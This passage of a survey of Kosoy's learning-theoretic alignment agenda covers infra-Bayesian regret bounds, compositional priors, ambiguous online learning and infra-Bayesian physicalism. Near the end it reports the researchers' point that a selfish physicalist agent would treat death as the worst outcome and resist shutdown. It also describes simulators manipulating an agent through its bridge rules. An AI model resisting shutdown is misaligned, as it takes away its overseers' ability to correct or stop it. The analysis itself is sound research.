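Here p is the learner's set of probabilities, and M ranges over the models whose predictions have an average squared Hellinger distance of at most ε² from the estimate. Hellinger distance runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no outcome in common.

A version of the password game illustrates the formula. The password has 10 bits, so there are 1,024 candidates, and the learner tries one complete password per round for a reward of 1 if it is correct. Suppose the learner estimates that every password fails. However it spreads its guesses, it tries at least one password with probability 1/1,024 or less. The model in which that password is correct differs from the estimate only when the learner tries it, so the average squared distance is at most 1/1,024. In that model, the learner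 misses at least 1,023/1,024 of the available reward.

If ε = 1/32, then ε² = 1/1,024 and the coefficient is at least 0.999. In the regret bounds, ε shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. Large losses therefore remain possible until T is around 1,000, about as many rounds as a brute-force search takes.

Foster, Golowich and Han's upper bound on regret is roughly T times the coefficient, plus a term for the difficulty of estimating the model. If the coefficient shrinks in proportion to ε, regret grows about as fast as √T. Appel and Kosoy call the resulting account of regret almost tight. It supplies much of what Kosoy wanted from Direction 11, including the lower bounds, but it doesn't reduce the difficulty of a class to a single number, since the coefficient depends on ε and estimation adds a separate term.

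### The robust version

In her later review comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy reported that Appel had made "substantial progress" on infra-Bayesian regret bounds by generalizing these coefficients, and that a paper would follow. She and Appel announced the paper in April 2025.

In the new theory, a model assigns each action a convex set of probability distributions. In every round, the environment may choose any distribution from the set, and its choice may depend on the learner's past actions. Appel and Kosoy had to change the coefficient in several ways to allow for this. They made the distance one-sided, because an estimate can be more precise than a true model without contradicting it. If a model allows arm A to give a reward between 0.4 and 0.8, an estimate of exactly 0.6 is at distance zero from the model, but an estimate of 0.9 is not.

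They also changed the loss so that it compares the model's worst-case benchmark with the reward that the learner's estimate predicts. Finally, they softened the cutoff at ε². A model at twice the permitted squared distance now counts with half its weight, whereas the older version ignored it. Without this change, they couldn't prove any regret bound for models beyond the cutoff.

The learner still needs a way to produce estimates, and Appel and Kosoy's method works like a prediction market. Each model has a bettor with a share of the total wealth. Whenever the market's odds conflict with the model, the bettor bets against them. The algorithm sets the odds so that total wealth stays the same whatever the outcome. If the odds kept conflicting with a true model, its bettor would profit reliably and eventually own more than all the wealth in the market, which is impossible.

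With K models and a permitted failure probability of δ, the accumulated error relative to any true model is therefore at most ln(2K/δ). For δ = 1%, that is about 12 for a thousand models and about 19 for a million. The number of models thus hardly affects how much data the learner needs, although the algorithm has to keep track of a bettor for each one.

An accurate market can still overestimate rewards. Suppose a true model guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from an arm, the arm yields 0.8, and the market keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the model, so the model's bettor has no reason to bet against it. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, who profits when rewards fall short of the market's predictions. This keeps the total overestimate from growing faster than about √T.

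The coefficient and the market together give an upper bound on regret for any problem in the framework. The lower bound is weaker than in the classical theory. For example, if the coefficient shrinks as the square root of ε, the upper bound grows as T^(3/4), ignoring estimation errors, while the lower bound grows only as T^(1/2). Even so, the bounds show that if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the estimation errors grow more slowly than T, the algorithm's regret grows as a power of T below 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve such a rate.

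For linear bandits, the paper replaces the square of the hypothesis dimension in Kosoy's earlier bound with the dimension itself. This removes the tenfold excess in the ten-dimensional example. The new proof assumes finitely many actions and observations, but the bound doesn't depend on how many there are.

The coefficient also measures difficulty without depending on linearity, which is what Kosoy had wanted from an infra-Bayesian eluder dimension. It isn't an analogue of that dimension, and she and Appel don't present it as one, but it reduces the need for Direction 3.2, much as Foster's work changed Direction 11.

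### Reinforcement learning

Appel and Kosoy apply the theory to reinforcement learning by treating a whole episode as one round. The learner's "action" is then its policy for the episode, and its "observation" is everything that happens until the episode ends. The environments are robust Markov decision processes, in which each state and action comes with a set of permitted distributions over the next state and reward. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T episodes, regret is at most proportional to

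H × √(S³ × A × T),

apart from logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound, with rewards on the same scale, was proportional to H × (S × A × T²)^(1/3).

The new bound grows more slowly than the old one with the number of episodes, T, but faster with the number of states, S. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two bounds are equal when T = S⁷ × A, where A is the number of actions. For ten states and two actions, this is 20 million episodes. The new bound is better only for runs longer than this, so the advance is more theoretical than practical.

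The earlier bound comes from research on learning in multi-agent games and appears to be the theorem by Tian and colleagues that Kosoy had hoped to include as a special case. Appel and Kosoy confirm that their framework contains the earlier one.

Their proof replaces each environment with a simpler surrogate that makes predictions about only one recommended action per state and step. For that action, the surrogate guarantees only that a certain expected value is above a threshold. If the original model is true, so is the surrogate, and a learner with low regret on the surrogate also has low regret on the original. The surrogates consist of inequalities, which Kosoy had excluded from her bandit theorem. Evidently inequalities are manageable when there are finitely many states and actions, even though they can make learning very slow when the arms form a continuous space.

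This goes a considerable way towards Direction 3.1, but the environment still has few enough states to list, and it resets after every episode. Resets, which the real world lacks, limit the damage from a mistake to one episode, so the theorem avoids the problem of traps.

The algorithm is also not computationally efficient, as Appel and Kosoy acknowledge. They leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm could achieve regret proportional to √T in this setting. Other researchers have found one for games in which the learner can see its opponent's moves. Appel and Kosoy consider that assumption unnatural for their purpose, because their "opponent" stands for the parts of the world that the learner cannot model.

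Kosoy's next paper, on ambiguous online learning, is part of her search for a usable prior. In May 2026, a different line of research produced what its developers called the first proof-of-concept implementation of infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning. The program handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, so it is closer to a bandit algorithm than to the full theory of Direction 3.1. It keeps a set of imprecise hypotheses, updates them by the infra-Bayesian rule and chooses the action with the best worst-case outcome.

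The agent had lower worst-case regret than classical reinforcement learning agents in a test where some of the uncertainty had no known probabilities. This is encouraging but not very surprising, since the agent was designed to do well on this kind of measure. It also found the best strategy in Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a large prize in a box only if it expects the agent to leave a smaller prize behind. The experiments show that a computer can apply the rule to small problems, but they are too small to establish how the computation required grows with problem size, which is the subject of Direction 3.3.

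### The link to Garrabrant induction

In a review comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy also claimed that Appel's generalization had "important connections to Garrabrant induction". Garrabrant induction, named after Scott Garrabrant, is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It also uses a market, in which traders buy and sell bets on the statements and the prices serve as probabilities. The prices count as reasonable if no trader with a feasible strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

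Garrabrant induction and infra-Bayesianism are both responses to limited computing power. A Garrabrant inductor is uncertain about facts that follow from its existing information because it hasn't had time to derive them. An infra-Bayesian learner leaves parts of its environment undescribed because modeling them would take too much computation. Kosoy wrote that the new results were "finally sketching a unified picture" of the two.

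The published paper supports a more modest claim. Appel and Kosoy cite work by Garrabrant and colleagues as one of three inspirations for their prediction market, and both theories use the same form of argument to show that no bettor can profit reliably. But the main text contains no theorem that derives one method from the other or places both in a common framework, and no separate proof has been found.

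In the overview, Kosoy objected that Garrabrant induction's guarantees concern beliefs and not success in achieving goals, and that they hold only in the long run, without useful rates. Appel and Kosoy's new market addresses both objections, because its estimates are used directly to make decisions and have explicit error bounds. However, it makes predictions about observations, not about unproved mathematical statements, so it doesn't replace Garrabrant induction.

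### Whether the worst case is the right standard

All these results assume that an agent should judge an action by its worst case, a rule called maximin. Other rules can lead to different choices. In the example with arms A and B, a maximin agent chooses B, because B's worst case is 0.5 and A's is 0.4. An agent that used the midpoint of each range would choose A, at 0.6 against 0.55. An agent that wanted to minimize the most it could lose through a wrong choice would also choose A, because it could miss out on at most 0.2 per round with A (if A yields 0.4 and B yields 0.6), but up to 0.3 with B.

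There is some evidence that people reason in a maximin way. Kosoy discusses the Ellsberg paradox, an experiment in which one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture. Whether a bet pays $100 for red or for black, people typically value it less when the ball comes from the unknown urn. No single probability explains this, because the values of the red and black bets on any one urn should add up to $100. Maximin explains it if the probability of red in the unknown urn can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, since each bet on that urn is then worth $40, while each bet on the known urn is worth $50. But a rule that describes people's choices isn't necessarily right for an ideal agent.

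A derivation from axioms would be a stronger argument. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published one for maximin in 1989, but their axioms include an aversion to uncertainty, which someone who doubts the rule may not accept. In her review comment, Kosoy mentioned a conjecture about a possible axiomatic characterization of maximin within infra-Bayesianism. She wrote that, if true, it "would go a long way to allaying any concerns" about whether the rule is correct.

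She gave no probability or date for a proof, and no proof has come to light. The regret bounds don't depend on the conjecture, since they hold whether or not maximin is the best rule. But an agent with good reason to use another rule has less reason to care about regret measured this way. An axiomatic defence of maximin would also not be enough to persuade people who reject infra-Bayesianism on other grounds, as David Matolcsi did in a mostly critical review in February 2023.

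### Outcomes for Directions 3 and 11

Kosoy set no deadline for the announced bandit paper or for any of these directions, so none of them can be late. The bandit paper counts as met, since it appeared in May 2024. The conjecture about maximin is still open, and for a proof of the link to Garrabrant induction the label is "no report found". The research directions from April 2023 have these labels:

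- Direction 3.1, full reinforcement learning: partly met. The 2025 bound covers environments that have a finite list of states and reset after each episode.
- Direction 3.2, an infra-Bayesian eluder dimension: replaced. Appel and Kosoy generalized the decision-estimation coefficient instead, though neither has said that they gave up the original idea.
- Direction 3.3, computational complexity: still open. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm for reinforcement learning is inefficient, and they don't know whether a polynomial-time algorithm could match its √T growth.
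- Direction 3.4, more general beliefs: no report found. The 2024 and 2025 papers both use ordinary convex sets of probability distributions.
- Direction 11, a canonical dimension for reinforcement learning: partly met. Foster and his collaborators did the main work, and had published much of it before Kosoy listed the problem.

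## The search for a prior that can be computed

Appel and Kosoy's 2025 algorithm for reinforcement learning has a good regret bound but is too slow for large problems. A faster learner would need something like the frugal universal prior, which hasn't been found yet. Its hypotheses would be easy to compute with and still rich enough for the real world. In 2023 Kosoy proposed three mathematical languages for expressing these hypotheses. She and her students have since published running-time results for one language and announced a draft about another, but the draft doesn't seem to have appeared.

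### Four requirements

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy asks for a prior, or more precisely a family of priors, with four properties:

- It gives simpler hypotheses a higher probability.
- It is rich enough to contain sophisticated models of the real world.
- For each hypothesis, an algorithm can feasibly find a policy that is close to optimal.
- If the world has no traps, a feasible algorithm can learn the true hypothesis with a good regret bound.

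Her suggested standard for "feasible" is polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For planning, that size would include the lengths of the agent's history and of the hypothesis's description. She thinks the learning requirement is probably stricter than the planning requirement, because a learner has to act well without being told which hypothesis is true.

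AIXI's prior makes planning and learning infeasible, and priors over small Markov decision processes aren't rich enough. Kosoy gave no probability or date for finding a prior that combines all four properties. She called her three languages "candidate starting points" and thought the right answer might combine several of them.

### Why the hypotheses need structure

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that the time needed to plan in an unstructured MDP and the data needed to learn it both grow with the number of states. Even 20 objects with ten possible states each have 10^20 joint states, and a computer examining a billion of these per second would take about 3,200 years to get through them all.

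If the 20 objects don't affect each other, however, 20 tables with ten states each describe the whole system, and a planner can deal with one table at a time. Kosoy hopes to exploit this kind of structure. The world may consist of spatially separate parts, or of processes that run on different scales of space or time. She wants a compositional language, which builds complicated descriptions out of simpler ones, and she wants every description in it to be easy to compute with.

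AIXI's hypotheses are programs, which are compositional too. But a short program can run for an extremely long time, or forever. Kosoy suspects that time limits don't solve this because they are unrelated to how a program is put together.

### Compositional polytope-MDPs

Direction 1.1 starts from small MDPs without traps and combines them using two operations. One places two environments side by side, where they don't interact and only one changes at a time. For example, a person can plan next month's exercise and next month's research more or less independently.

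The other operation creates a hierarchy of timescales. Someone planning a trip to Paris has to book a hotel, navigate a website and move a finger to the right key, but doesn't have to plan yet how to walk down the airport escalator. Suppose a shopkeeper decides every minute whether to serve customers or restock the shelves, and can spend any share x of the time serving, up to 0.8. The shop has quiet months and busy months, and the probability that a busy month follows a quiet one is 0.1 + 0.5x. A monthly planner can treat x as its action and ignore the individual minutes. Choosing x = 0.8 raises the probability to 0.5, and the minute-by-minute planner then has the goal of serving 80% of the time. Kosoy thinks this gives a natural definition of instrumental values, the things an agent pursues because they serve a larger goal.

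With more activities, the achievable shares of time form a polytope, a shape with flat sides. If the reward is a linear function of the shares, finding the best shares is a linear programming problem, which computers can solve in polynomial time. Kosoy's main claim is that the optimal policy for a whole environment can be computed in time polynomial in the length of its description. A short description can specify an enormous environment, because one definition can be reused in many places. For example, 20 nested timescales, each with ten states that all contain the same faster environment, again give 10^20 states.

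If the claim is right, the language meets the requirement about planning. But Kosoy published the argument as a sketch, and it depends on restrictive assumptions:

- Parts that exist side by side can't affect each other, whereas real objects collide.
- Their rewards have to add up, so the language can't directly express a task that pays only if two parts succeed together.
- The slower timescales have to be much slower than the faster ones.
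- The description has to list the corners of some polytopes as well as their sides. A 20-dimensional cube has only 40 sides but 1,048,576 corners, so the description itself can become very long.

The claim also concerns an agent that already knows its environment. Kosoy's next steps were to prove regret bounds for agents that have to learn it, first with any algorithm and then with an efficient one. She also wanted to add more operations, create an infra-Bayesian version, and let the language describe how an agent's raw observations and actions correspond to the states and actions of the model.

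In her later review comment, Kosoy mentioned an unpublished draft on compositional polytope-MDPs by people she had mentored in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. She described it as "hopefully to be completed some time during '25". Few results in the agenda have a date attached, but this one is tentative and she gave no probability. 2025 is over, and no finished version has come to light. The label is "no report found", because the students may have abandoned the draft, may still be working on it, or may have finished it without publishing.

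### String machines

A finite automaton has a fixed list of states, reads symbols one at a time and changes state according to a table. To determine whether the twentieth symbol from the end of a string of 0s and 1s is a 1, it needs 2^20 = 1,048,576 states, because the string could end after any symbol and the current state must therefore always encode the last 20.

Yet the same machine can be drawn as just 20 boxes in a row, each holding one symbol and passing it to the next box when a new symbol arrives. Cataltepe and Kosoy (2024) give this mismatch as their motivation in *Time complexity for deterministic string machines*. Earlier algorithms for learning automata slow down as the number of states grows, and that number can be exponentially large even when the automaton has a short description.

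String machines, the subject of Direction 1.2, are Kosoy's way of building automata from string diagrams. In a string diagram, boxes stand for operations, and wires carry something from one box to the next. A string machine turns the diagram into a computation by assigning a set of states to each type of wire and a function to each type of box. The function takes the states on the box's incoming wires and returns the states on its outgoing wires. Applying the functions in order runs the machine.

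When the diagram is a chain of letters, this is an ordinary automaton reading a word. When branches merge, as in the logical formula "(p and q) or r", it is a tree automaton, in which the "and" box takes two states and returns one. Kosoy uses category theory, the mathematics of how transformations combine, to treat both cases and many others in the same way. Because the functions can include randomness, the diagrams can also describe MDPs.

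Unusually, the framework lets one box output a new diagram, which another box then runs. A machine can use this to repeat a step until the result stops changing. At each step, it compares the old result with the new one. If they are equal, it outputs a diagram that reads off the answer. Otherwise, it outputs a diagram that contains the whole procedure again. The language can therefore express any computer program, but this has the drawback of allowing programs that run forever. Kosoy wrote in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that there are natural ways to "throttle" this power.

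As next steps, Kosoy proposed finding out which computational problems the language can express, seeing how this depends on the categories used, and studying algorithms for planning and learning with it. Under a separate direction, on agents that learn about computations, she proposed a more specific learning problem. Known algorithms can identify an automaton through queries that either request its output on a chosen input or propose an automaton and return an input on which the proposal is wrong. The number of queries is polynomial in the number of states, and Kosoy wanted it to depend on the length of the string-machine description instead.

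There has been some progress on the first step. In April 2024 Ali Cataltepe, whom Kosoy had mentored in MATS, posted *Time complexity for deterministic string machines* on the Alignment Forum, and the paper with Kosoy followed in May. According to the post, the original framework had no way to limit running time independently of how the data is represented, and it didn't naturally prevent the output from growing exponentially with the input. Such growth is easy to produce, since a row of 30 machines that each write every symbol twice turns a single symbol into more than a billion.

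Cataltepe's solution is to give every piece of data a degree, which behaves like a size. The degree of two pieces joined together is at most the sum of their degrees, and the maps the framework allows can't raise the degree. For machines with finitely many states, this leads to guarantees about output size and running time. Kosoy called the solution "a rather elegant method" in her review comment, and added a note to the overview describing it as an "initial foray" into how expressive the language is.

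The goal of studying expressiveness therefore counts as partly met. The results cover deterministic machines, but a realistic model of the world would need randomness or some other way to represent uncertainty. They also concern running a machine that someone has already specified. Planning and learning algorithms are labelled "no report found".

### Infra-Bayesian logic

In ordinary logic, the predicate "is red" corresponds to the set of all red things. In infra-Bayesian logic, the subject of Direction 1.3, a predicate corresponds to an infradistribution, a generalization of the convex sets of probability distributions that infra-Bayesianism uses as hypotheses. This lets logical statements express uncertainty, including uncertainty without exact probabilities.

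In the simplest case, the logical operations act directly on the convex sets. "And" keeps the overlap of two sets, so "the probability of rain is between 0.3 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 0.8" becomes the range from 0.5 to 0.6. The result of "or" must also be convex, so "between 0 and 0.4, or between 0.6 and 1" becomes the whole range from 0 to 1, including the gap in the middle.

Some laws of ordinary logic fail as a result. For example, adding "and exactly 0.5" to the combined statement leaves 0.5 possible. Adding it to each half before joining them with "or" leaves nothing possible, because neither half allows 0.5. In ordinary logic, the two procedures always give the same answer.

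Kosoy finds this logic natural for describing infra-Bayesian environments. The main part of such an environment is a rule that assigns each state and action an infradistribution over what happens next, and a logical formula can express this rule. She would like to use a higher-order version, in which statements can be about predicates as well as individual things. This would require giving a meaning to predicates of predicates, predicates of those, and so on. Kosoy wrote that the higher-order semantics were "not fully defined because of some technical difficulties", which she didn't specify. A first-order version, whose statements are only about individual things, is fully defined but seemed less natural to her.

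She also saw hints that the simplest version, which has only whole statements joined by words such as "and" and "or", might be easier to compute with than the classical version. This would be valuable because no efficient algorithm is known for deciding whether a set of classical statements can all be true together. In 2023 she considered it unclear whether the simplest version was easier.

Kosoy gave no separate list of next steps for this direction, but the natural ones would be to fill the two gaps by completing the higher-order semantics and finding out how hard the simple version is. She didn't mention infra-Bayesian logic among the new results in her review comment, and no later solution to either problem has come to light, so the label is "no report found".

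### Deep learning as a possible answer

Kosoy found it plausible that deep learning algorithms such as the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, are learning algorithms for the frugal universal prior. Direction 2 is to explain rigorously which patterns these networks are biased toward learning and why they generalize to new data. If Kosoy is right, that explanation would also show what the prior is.

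Kosoy gave the direction low priority because many academics already worked on deep learning theory and because a breakthrough might help companies build more capable AI. She advised alignment researchers to work on it only if they felt especially well placed and had the discipline to withhold dangerous results. Her forecast that a pretty good theory would exist within a decade doesn't depend on whether transformers embody the prior she is looking for. Direction 2 is still open, and it would count as a success for her agenda only if the theory also identified a prior with the four properties.

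### Ambiguous online learning

Kosoy's own work turned to a simpler problem. A learner can build up a complicated model one part at a time, but this requires a definition of a partial model and a way to tell whether the learner has got it right. Infra-Bayesianism already has partial models, but they are evaluated by worst-case reward, so the treatment of whatever a model leaves open depends heavily on the agent's reward. In the June 2025 post announcing *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy wrote that learning a model piece by piece shouldn't depend so strongly on the reward.

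In ordinary online learning, a learner repeatedly sees a case, predicts its label and then finds out the actual label. The theory makes no assumption about how often different cases occur and counts mistakes in the worst case, but it usually assumes that each case has one correct label. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) lets the true rule allow several correct labels. For example, physics and a car's design limit where the car can be a moment from now, but its exact position depends on the driver. Similarly, Python's syntax determines which symbols can follow a piece of code, but not which one the programmer will type.

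A round of ambiguous online learning works as follows:

1. The learner sees a case x.
2. It predicts a set of labels, α.
3. It sees the actual label y, which must be one that the true rule h allows for x.
4. The prediction is correct if α contains y and every label in α is one that h allows. In symbols, y ∈ α ⊆ h(x).

Suppose the code so far is "2==". The next symbol could be 3 or x, but not #. If the programmer types 3, the prediction {3, x} is correct, and so is {3}. The prediction {x} is an overconfidence mistake, because it excludes 3. The prediction {3, x, #} is an underconfidence mistake, because it allows #, which the true rule forbids. The learner observes only the 3, so it may never detect an underconfidence mistake.

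The learner doesn't have to name every allowed label. No learner could guarantee that, because an allowed label that never occurs may be indistinguishable from a forbidden one.

A coin game based on one of Kosoy's examples shows why this is difficult. The game has an endless supply of numbered coins. One has heads on both sides, and the others can land either way. In each round, an opponent picks a coin and the learner predicts {heads} or {heads, tails}. The opponent then chooses the result, except that the double-headed coin can't land tails. If the learner always predicts {heads, tails}, the opponent can pick the double-headed coin every time, and every prediction is wrong. If the learner always predicts {heads}, the opponent can pick ordinary coins and make them all land tails.

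The learner does better by predicting {heads, tails} the first 99 times it sees each coin and then switching to {heads}. If a coin lands tails, it must be ordinary, so the learner predicts {heads, tails} for it from then on. Over 10,000 rounds, this strategy makes at most 99 underconfidence mistakes, all on the double-headed coin. The opponent must use an ordinary coin for 100 rounds to cause one overconfidence mistake, so there can be at most 100 of those. The total is at most 199, and Kosoy's general lower bound shows that no deterministic strategy can guarantee fewer than 100.

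Her main theorem is that every class of rules with finitely many labels behaves in one of three ways. Over N rounds, the best guaranteed number of mistakes:

- stays below a fixed limit, however large N is;
- grows roughly as the square root of N, as in the coin game; or
- equals N, so that every prediction may be wrong.

Ordinary online learning has only the first and last possibilities. A number called the Littlestone dimension, the most mistakes that an opponent can force, separates them. Kosoy defines an ambiguous version of this dimension and proves that it gives the exact number of mistakes when there is a fixed limit. If the ambiguous dimension is infinite but the ordinary dimension is finite when each set of allowed labels counts as a single label, the number of mistakes is bounded, apart from logarithmic factors, by a multiple of

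P × √(L × N).

Here L is the ordinary dimension, and P is the number of labels needed to identify any of the allowed sets. For instance, if the allowed positions of an object always form a rectangular box, P is 2, because two opposite corners determine the box in any number of dimensions.

Ambiguity can make learning much slower. With 1,000 coins, one of them double-headed, an opponent can force 999 mistakes in a million rounds. If someone told the learner after each round which results had been possible, it would need to make only one mistake. In general, an ordinary online learner can handle any set of 1,000 rules with at most nine mistakes.

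Researchers already knew the same three rates of growth from "apple tasting", a problem in which a learner can find out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. Kosoy proves that one can translate any apple-tasting problem into an ambiguous one with the same optimal number of mistakes, which explains the match.

### How far the paper is from the prior

The theorem is about the number of mistakes, but the frugal universal prior must also allow fast computation. As Kosoy presents them, her two algorithms are impractical for rich sets of rules. The one that makes the fewest possible mistakes considers every set of labels in every round, and 30 labels have more than a billion subsets. It must also calculate the ambiguous dimension of the rules that remain.

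The algorithm behind the square-root bound keeps a weight for each rule that fits the observations. Whenever a prediction is too broad for a rule, the algorithm increases that rule's weight. It predicts a label only if rules with nearly all of the weight allow that label, so its predictions become narrower over time, much as in the coin game. But it has to go through all the rules, and there are about 10^30 rules with descriptions of 100 bits. The variant for infinite classes also needs many rules.

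The setting is simpler than the world the agenda is about. The learner takes no actions and receives no rewards, the rules contain no probabilities, and the true rule must be among the candidates. The last condition is less strict than usual because a rule can leave a lot open, but it still excludes nonrealizability. Kosoy reports that classical methods for removing this condition don't seem to work here. Her other open questions include rules that predict sets of probability distributions and problems with infinitely many labels. The theory also treats all rules in a class equally, with no preference for simple ones.

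Kosoy had announced the paper as "interesting preliminary results" and did not claim to have found the prior. The announcement counts as fulfilled because the paper appeared. She told a reader of the announcement that she had chosen deterministic prediction as a relatively easy place to start. She conjectured that compositionality is a key missing ingredient in efficient learning algorithms with strong guarantees.

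### Kosoy's assessment in 2025

In her review comment, Kosoy wrote that the problem of frugal compositional languages was "still very much open". She had noticed a possible connection with categorical systems theory, a mathematical language for building systems out of parts, but reported no result from it.

In her announcement of *Ambiguous Online Learning*, she called the paper her "first rigorous foray into compositional learning theory". In unpublished work, she had found that the ambiguous dimension behaves well under some ways of splitting a class of rules into parts. This result is encouraging for the idea of learning part by part, but her attempts to turn it into efficient algorithms "haven't produced much so far".

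Kosoy also doubted that she had chosen the best version of the problem. Her work with Appel on regret bounds suggested letting the learner predict just one label. This is easier, and it matches their finding that an estimate can be more precise than the true model without contradicting it. She wrote that she was "currently more optimistic about other approaches to compositional learning theory" and told readers to "stay tuned!", but did not describe those approaches.

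This is her latest known assessment of the search, and there is no known report from 2026. The problem of finding the prior is still open, as is Direction 1 as a whole. The change of approach suggests that the problem was harder than it looked from the 2023 list of next steps, since none of the published work includes an efficient learning algorithm for any of the three languages. The change is not strong evidence that the prior can't exist, because Kosoy has reported no impossibility result.

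## Infra-Bayesian physicalism and the monotonicity problem

An agent whose hypotheses describe the world only through its own inputs and outputs has a privileged viewpoint, even if its prior is easy to compute. In November 2021, Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proposed agents that instead form hypotheses about the physical world and about which computations it runs. Kosoy later renamed the theory Formal Computational Realism, and direction 18 of the 2023 overview belongs to this line of research. The theory had the strange consequence that an agent could never place negative value on a computation being run, which is known as the monotonicity problem. Kosoy has since found a possible solution, but nobody has yet proved that an agent using it can learn.

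### The trouble with a private viewpoint

An agent can't predict its camera's pixels from the laws of physics alone. It also needs "bridge rules", which locate the camera in the universe and translate particles or fields into pixels. Kosoy and Appel think these rules probably take more information to specify than the laws themselves.

Suppose someone throws a towel over the camera of an agent like AIXI, and every pixel turns black. The hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever all the pixels are black is only slightly longer than the ordinary hypothesis, because the event is easy to describe in pixels. The agent will therefore take it seriously. The same event is extremely complicated to describe in terms of particles, so a physicist would dismiss the hypothesis.

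Such an agent also takes its own existence for granted, so it can't count evolution's explanation of how it came to exist as evidence for the theory. The agent may also be open to attack from beings in a hypothetical universe. They could simulate its experiences and record them somewhere easy to describe, which would make the bridge rules short. As Kosoy explained on AXRP, saving 100 bits would make the simulation look 2^100 times more likely relative to the real world. The simulators could then make a false prediction that leads the agent to do something irreversible.

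Kosoy and Appel argue that bridge rules can be hard to learn even if they are short. An agent with the Solomonoff prior should learn thousand-bit bridge rules after a limited number of mistakes, but for practical algorithms the difficulty of learning can grow much faster than the length of the hypothesis, as it does in the password game. Limiting the number of mistakes is also not enough if one of them could be a disaster.

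### The construction

The theory is built from these objects:

1. A computational universe, γ, assigns an output to every program under consideration. If there are three programs and each outputs one bit, there are 2³ = 8 computational universes. The agent doesn't know which of them is correct.
2. A physical universe, φ, is a complete history of the world. Each hypothesis can describe it in its own terms, such as particles or fields.
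3. A hypothesis, Θ, is a joint belief about γ and φ. For example, it may link the output of a program to the number that appears on a screen. Formally, Θ is a convex set of "contributions", which are like probability distributions except that the total can be less than 1.
4. The set α contains every computational universe that the physical facts leave open. If all the members of α agree on a program's output, the physical world runs that program.
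5. The bridge transform turns Θ into a belief about γ, α and φ together. In the simplest case, it allows a combination only if Θ permits the same φ with every member of α.
6. The loss function, L(γ, α), measures how bad an outcome is. It depends on what programs output and on which of them the world runs.

Marcus Ogren illustrates the fourth object with multiplication in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025). If someone works out 7 × 9, every member of α gives 63. If one member gives 16 and another gives 42, then nothing in the physical world depends on the product, which means nobody has calculated it or ever arranged 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid.

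The bridge transform can also yield probabilities. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, the agent has no idea which, and the only physical trace is a lamp that lights with probability 0.9 if the output is 0 and 0.2 if it is 1. Kosoy and Appel proved that the highest probability that the program is not running is 1 minus the distance between the two distributions, which is 1 − (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.3. The program therefore runs with probability at least 0.7. If the lamp behaved the same way in both cases, the minimum probability that it runs would be 0. The maximum is always 1, which causes the monotonicity problem.

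This test only works if the agent leaves the program's output open, without assigning probabilities to the possible outputs, which is why the theory needs infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy told a reader that with ordinary Bayesian hypotheses, the transform "degenerates" and more or less every program counts as running.

The agent finds itself in the world by looking for its own source code, a program that takes a history of observations and actions and returns the next action. If the world runs this program on a history that ends with a red room, the agent sees a red room. The number of copies that see exactly the same history makes no difference. Kosoy doubts that this number is well defined, since a computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors could count as one copy or two.

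To evaluate a policy π, the agent applies the transform to each hypothesis in its prior, combines the results according to the hypotheses' weights, and considers only the possibilities that are consistent with π. It then takes the worst case:

loss(π) = max over θ of Σ θ(γ, α) · L(γ, α),

where θ ranges over the remaining contributions and the sum is over all pairs of γ and α. The best policy is the one with the lowest loss.

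Kosoy and Appel define "consistent with π" so that the agent is responsible only for histories it has lived through, meaning that the world also ran its program at every earlier step. They added this restriction because someone might simulate the agent with false memories, and an agent that took responsibility for the simulation's choices could never trust its own memory enough to learn. They called the definition tentative.

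Because the loss depends only on computations, the agent doesn't care what carries them out. It values a simulated tree as much as a real one, which some people will find unacceptable. But all physicalist agents' loss functions take the same kind of input, so the goals of agents with different sensors can be compared.

As a check, Kosoy and Appel translated ordinary hypotheses, which do separate the agent from its environment, into the new framework. They proved that the losses in the two frameworks agree as long as the environment never simulates the agent in situations that don't occur. But they assumed that all the sets involved are finite and proved no regret bounds.

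### Why the agent cannot object to a program

The monotonicity problem follows from a reasonable requirement:

1. Any description of the physical world might be a rough version of a more detailed one. Kosoy's example on AXRP was that something smaller than quantum fields might encode many suffering people.
2. Kosoy and Appel wanted a more detailed description to narrow the agent's beliefs without adding new possibilities. The rough description must therefore already allow for every program that a detailed one might reveal.
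3. As a result, the agent can be certain that a program is running but never that it isn't.
4. The agent judges every policy by its worst case. If it dislikes a program, the worst case is that the program is running, and nothing the agent does can rule this out.

Suppose a computer can simulate a person in agony, and the agent assigns a loss of 10 if this program runs and 0 if it doesn't. The worst-case loss is 10 whether or not the agent starts the program, because the program may already be running somewhere else. The agent therefore has no reason to leave the computer off. If another program simulates a happy person, with a loss of 0 if it runs and 10 if it doesn't, starting it reduces the worst-case loss from 10 to 0.

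Kosoy and Appel proved that this holds in general. Any loss function leads to the same evaluations as a monotonic one, which never increases when more programs run. A selfish agent, one that cares only about its own experiences, must therefore regard death as the worst possible outcome and can never be worse off for having another copy. Kosoy and Appel noted that this would make it harder to get a selfish agent to shut down. For an agent with wider concerns, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about, and adding another world, however bad, never makes things worse overall.

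Such an agent can still prefer a good society to a bad one, because it can want the good one's program to run. Kosoy and Appel therefore argued that an AI with a monotonic version of its user's goals would probably do nearly what the user wanted, with two exceptions. If the only options were total destruction and something worse, the AI might choose the worse one. It might also create several separate worlds, some good and some terrible. They thought the first situation would arise only after something had already gone badly wrong, and that the AI would usually have no incentive to create such a mix of worlds. They also warned that they could easily have overlooked other failures.

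### Kosoy's assessments from 2021 to 2025

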